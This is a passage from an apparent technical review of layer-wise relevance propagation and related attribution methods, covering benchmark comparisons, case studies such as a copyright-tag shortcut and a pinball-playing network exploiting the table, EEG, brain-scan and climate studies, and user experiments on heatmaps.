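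The two convolutional networks showed a similar split between the tests. On VGG-16, the new rule put 0.685 of the score on the object, compared with 0.613 for the stabilized basic rule. On ResNet-50, the results were much closer, at 0.719 for the new rule and 0.711 for the γ rule. In the deletion tests, the stabilized basic rule did best on VGG-16 and the γ rule did best on ResNet-50. The basic rule's result is notable because it is the LRP rule closest to gradient × input, and VGG-16 is much deeper than any small network.

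Another measure in the study checks whether the highest score falls on the object. An approximation of Shapley values led with 96.1%, partly because it gives every pixel in a large patch the same score, so it passed if any pixel in its best patch touched the object. When the researchers picked a pixel at random from that patch, the method lost its lead.

### Two small climate networks

The climate guide *Finding the right XAI method* is more relevant to small networks. Of its two networks for dating temperature maps, one was dense. The other had a single convolutional layer, followed by max pooling and two dense layers. The study scored each explanation method on five properties, relative to a random explanation:

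- *Robustness.* Similar maps should get similar scores.
- *Faithfulness.* Changing the high-scoring cells should change the prediction, as in a deletion test.
- *Complexity.* A few cells should carry most of the score.
- *Randomization.* The scores should change with the network's weights or the class being explained.
- *Localization.* The scores should fall in the expected region.

On both networks, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity but less well on randomization. Derivatives were about as robust and did better on randomization but worse on faithfulness and complexity. Averaging the derivatives over noisy inputs or noisy weights did not change this pattern.

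Derivatives can do badly on faithfulness even when they are exact, as in the simulations with known contributions. The study standardised the temperature of each cell, so a cell at its average temperature already has the value zero, and replacing it with zero changes nothing, however large its derivative.

Localization is harder to interpret on a climate map than in a photograph, because warming has no outline and someone has to choose the expected region in advance. The methods' results for localization, robustness and complexity also differed between the dense and convolutional networks, although both were small and had the same task. A ranking of the methods on one network may therefore not hold for the other.

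## Reports from science and medicine on what the scores revealed

In a few cases, heatmaps led researchers to discoveries they could then confirm. The clearest examples are flaws in training photographs and a loophole in a video game. Studies of brains and the climate mostly recovered patterns scientists already knew. Few of these studies also tried a simpler method, so they rarely show that relevance propagation was necessary.

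### A tag in the corner and a loophole in a game

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared the neural network CaffeNet with a Fisher vector model on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector model is an older kind of classifier that summarises small patches of an image statistically and then applies a linear classifier. CaffeNet and the Fisher vector model recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively. But LRP put nearly all of the Fisher vector model's relevance in the lower left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag.

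Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that the tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Cutting it out greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

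This check is convincing because it doesn't depend on the heatmap. However, the model that relied on the tag was not a neural network, and the discovery did not require exact conservation. Bach and colleagues used a stabilizer of 100 for this model because that value did best in a deletion test, even though it broke conservation. Covering each corner of the photographs in turn would probably have revealed the model's reliance on the tag too.

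Sensitivity analysis might have pointed to the same corner without showing which photographs had a tag. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* points out that in a linear classifier, a feature's squared derivative is the same whether or not the feature is present. Contributions, including gradient × input, do depend on whether it is present.

People who inspect heatmaps one at a time can miss such flaws. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that their deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, usually plain blue, that made the images square. They found the problem only after a program had grouped similar heatmaps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

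They also studied a network that had learned to play a pinball video game. The standard design for such networks is small, with three convolutional and two dense layers. After long training, the heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches and ignored the flippers. Recordings of the games showed that this was because the network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. The heatmaps prompted the researchers to look, but an attentive viewer could have noticed the trick from the recordings alone.

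### Imagined movements

Sturm, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification*, trained networks to tell which movement a person was imagining from electrical activity on the scalp (EEG). Each network had one hidden layer of 500 tanh units. A trial consisted of 301 time points from up to 118 electrodes, which makes 35,518 inputs. (The paper prints 33,518.)

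With the basic rule, relevance concentrated over the brain's motor areas, as neuroscientists would expect. The average maps closely resembled those from common spatial patterns, an established linear method. A classifier using that method was more accurate than the network for eight of the ten people, averaging 82% against the network's 75%.

LRP also produced a separate map for every moment of every trial. When the network was wrong or unsure, some of the relevance was at the front and back of the head. Sturm and colleagues suggest that visual activity and eye movements had influenced the network. They did not test this against a separate measurement of eye movements, and the front electrodes could also have been suppressors that helped the network subtract blinks.

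The study did not include a linear classifier trained on the same 35,518 inputs, which would also have given every electrode a score at every moment. Nor did it try sensitivity analysis or gradient × input. A comparison with gradient × input would have been informative because the basic rule can give different scores in a tanh network.

### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions* (2019), Böhle, Eitel and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and two dense layers to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. The network classified 88% of the test scans correctly. They applied the positive-only rule and added up the relevance in each area of a standard brain atlas. Much of the relevance fell in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which shrinks as the disease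 progresses.

As a check, the researchers measured the size of each patient's hippocampus. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there (correlation −0.56). The only other method they tried was guided backpropagation, whose scores had a correlation of 0.10 with hippocampal volume, not significantly different from zero. Guided backpropagation is a weak comparison because its heatmaps hardly change when a network's weights are scrambled. The study did not include plain derivatives, gradient × input or a linear model.

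Böhle and colleagues also count the much higher relevance in patients than in healthy people in LRP's favour. Conservation alone would produce this difference, because the network's score for Alzheimer's disease is higher for people it classifies as patients. The same effect might explain part of the −0.56. If patients with a small hippocampus also got higher scores, their relevance would tend to be higher throughout the brain. Dividing the relevance in the hippocampus by the patient's total relevance would remove this effect.

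The potentially new finding was that the maps differed considerably between patients. In one patient most of the relevance lay in the temporal lobe, and in another the frontal areas were prominent. Böhle and colleagues suggest that these differences might reflect stages or subtypes of the disease, but they did not test this against clinical records.

### What a review of brain imaging concluded

Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, found that LRP performed best whenever researchers compared it with other methods. They still question its usefulness, because gradient × input gives the same scores in ReLU networks and is much easier to program. In one study of multiple sclerosis, the two methods produced very similar maps. The objection is fair for the basic rule but does not apply to the positive-only rule that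 Böhle and colleagues used.

The review also criticises the comparisons themselves. In one, researchers trained the same network ten times and favoured LRP and guided backpropagation because their maps changed least. But if a network learns to use different brain areas each time, a correct explanation should change too. Thibeau-Sutre and others had already found that retraining changed the maps but not the accuracy. A method whose maps don't depend on the weights would also do well on such a test. Another comparison relied on visual impressions, and a third was the one by Böhle and colleagues.

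For brain images, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues recommend starting with plain derivatives or Grad-CAM, which are simple and have few settings. They suggest adding LRP because it provides a different kind of information, namely contributions.

They also describe a study in which radiologists rated Grad-CAM heatmaps of brain haemorrhages. The radiologists marked a map as incorrect if it left out any haemorrhage. The network had to detect only one to classify the scan correctly, so a map could describe the network accurately and still be marked incorrect. Expert ratings therefore partly measure whether a heatmap would be useful as a diagnosis, which an accurate explanation of the network may not be.

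### Ocean temperatures

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, used dense networks with two hidden layers of eight units each. One network classified monthly maps of sea surface temperature as El Niño or La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a cycle in the tropical Pacific. It labelled all 168 test months correctly. The relevance was mainly in the tropical Pacific and shifted between its centre and its east. This shift matched the types that other researchers had assigned to the same events.

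Linear regression produced a similar map but classified only 81.5% of the months correctly. Toms and colleagues infer that the network's nonlinearity was important, but this is doubtful because the labels came from an index that is an average of temperatures in one part of the Pacific. A linear model that averaged the same grid cells should make very few mistakes. Their regression instead weighted each cell by its own relationship with the index, so its errors do not show what a better linear model could achieve.

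The choice of LRP rule also limited what these heatmaps could show. Toms and colleagues used the positive-only rule in the upper layers and the $w^2$ rule in the first, which divides each hidden unit's relevance among the grid cells in proportion to their squared weights. Every heatmap is therefore a mixture of the same eight patterns, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. The temperatures affect only how much each pattern contributes. With a network this small, a researcher could plot all eight patterns and examine them directly.

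A second network predicted whether temperatures at a location in western North America would be above or below normal, with 67% accuracy about two months ahead. At longer lead times, the network's heatmaps and the regression maps both highlighted the tropical Pacific. For temperatures at the same time as the ocean map, the heatmaps highlighted mainly the North Pacific, while the regression maps still highlighted the tropics. Earlier research supports the role of the North Pacific, so in this case the heatmaps seem to have improved on the regression maps.

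Toms and colleagues also found similar regions without LRP, by using derivatives to adjust a blank map step by step until the network was as confident as possible in one answer. This method gives only one pattern per class, however, so it could not separate the two types of El Niño.

More recent studies have not settled whether LRP leads to new findings in small networks. The Lorenz network of Higgs and colleagues (2026) was small, but the researchers already knew the equations, so they were testing the methods rather than looking for new findings. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used large image networks and trained only a small final part to predict how authentic people would find an image. They used Grad-CAM and two methods that alter the image. The VGG networks predicted the ratings mainly by tracking image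 quality, so their heatmaps could show little about what makes an image look authentic, however accurately they explained the networks.

### Adding up scores over regions

Most of these studies relied on scores totaled or averaged over a brain area, an electrode or an object. Contributions suit this purpose because the shares of a group's inputs add up to the group's share of the output. Summing a group's squared derivatives measures only how strongly small changes within it could affect the output.

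The difference matters when the resolution changes. A pixel with a value of 4 and a weight of 2 has a contribution of 8 and a squared derivative of 4. If four smaller pixels replace it, each with the same value and a weight of 0.5, the output and the total contribution stay the same, but the squared derivatives add up to only 1. A finer brain scan could therefore lower an area's total sensitivity even if the network responded to the area in the same way.

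Bach and colleagues used pooling to measure how much a classifier relies on the background. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it:

$$\mu=\frac{\text{average relevance outside the box}}{\text{average relevance inside the box}}$$

The ratio divides the average relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. If the box fills 20% of a photograph and receives 60% of the relevance, the ratio is only about 0.17, although 40% of the relevance lies outside. The Fisher vector model had especially high ratios for boats and aeroplanes. In photographs of boats, most of its relevance fell on the water, so Bach and colleagues expect it to do badly with boats on land. CaffeNet's relevance lay mostly on the boats, although its average precision for them was only about six percentage points higher than the Fisher vector model's.

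Lapuschkin and colleagues summed relevance for each object in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall. As training went on, relevance shifted towards the corners of the playing field, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the wall. The new strategy was also visible in the games, so researchers could check the relevance totals against how the network played.

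Pooling relevance by brain area favors large areas because they contain more of the scan, so Böhle and colleagues also divided each area's relevance by its size or by the average for healthy people. When they divided by the healthy average, the ten highest-ranked areas varied considerably with the LRP settings. Pooling can also cancel positive and negative relevance within an area.

None of this requires LRP. Gradient × input scores also add up to the output, except for the part that comes from the biases, so an electrode's total over 301 time points would be just as easy to compute.

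### Whether heatmaps help people predict a network

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether LRP heatmaps help people predict a network's output in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They asked 64 people with a technical background whether VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each question, participants saw 12 similar photographs and the network's answers to them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1).

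The group with heatmaps answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, and the group without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The difference amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14, and the heatmaps accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's results. Both groups together did much better when the network was right:

| What the network did | Photographs | Right answer | Share of answers that were right |
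|---|---|---|---|
| Detected an animal that was there | 6 | Yes | 79.4% |
| Detected an animal that was not there | 4 | Yes | 46.9% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 4 | No | 36.7% |

Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, more than either group's average. Participants did not know the proportions, but their lower scores show how little they could anticipate. The heatmaps changed what people noticed. Features that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features participants mentioned with heatmaps and 55% without. But a heatmap can't highlight a general property such as contrast or blur, which may cause a mistake. The study did not include derivatives or any other attribution method.

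Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Some found benefits, many found no effect, and some found that the heatmaps made people perform worse. Benefits were more common when the task was about the network, such as predicting its answer, than when people had to classify the image themselves. The choice of attribution method had surprisingly little influence. For users, the difference between LRP and derivatives may matter less than the task.

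Attribution methods differ in appearance as well as accuracy, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating both the classifier and its heatmaps. They showed 200 people graphs of time series in which the highlighted region overlapped the decisive one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answers in 20 more.

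People predicted the classifier's output less accurately with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% accurate than with fully accurate ones, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did well. Some who predicted accurately still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. Small gains in a method's accuracy may therefore not help users, and people who predict a network's output accurately may not understand the network.

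Very simple models may not need heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite experiments in which 1,250 laypeople estimated a linear model's output better when it had two inputs instead of eight and they could see the weights. A neural network with a few inputs and hidden units is harder to follow than a two-input linear model, but its user can still look at the whole calculation.
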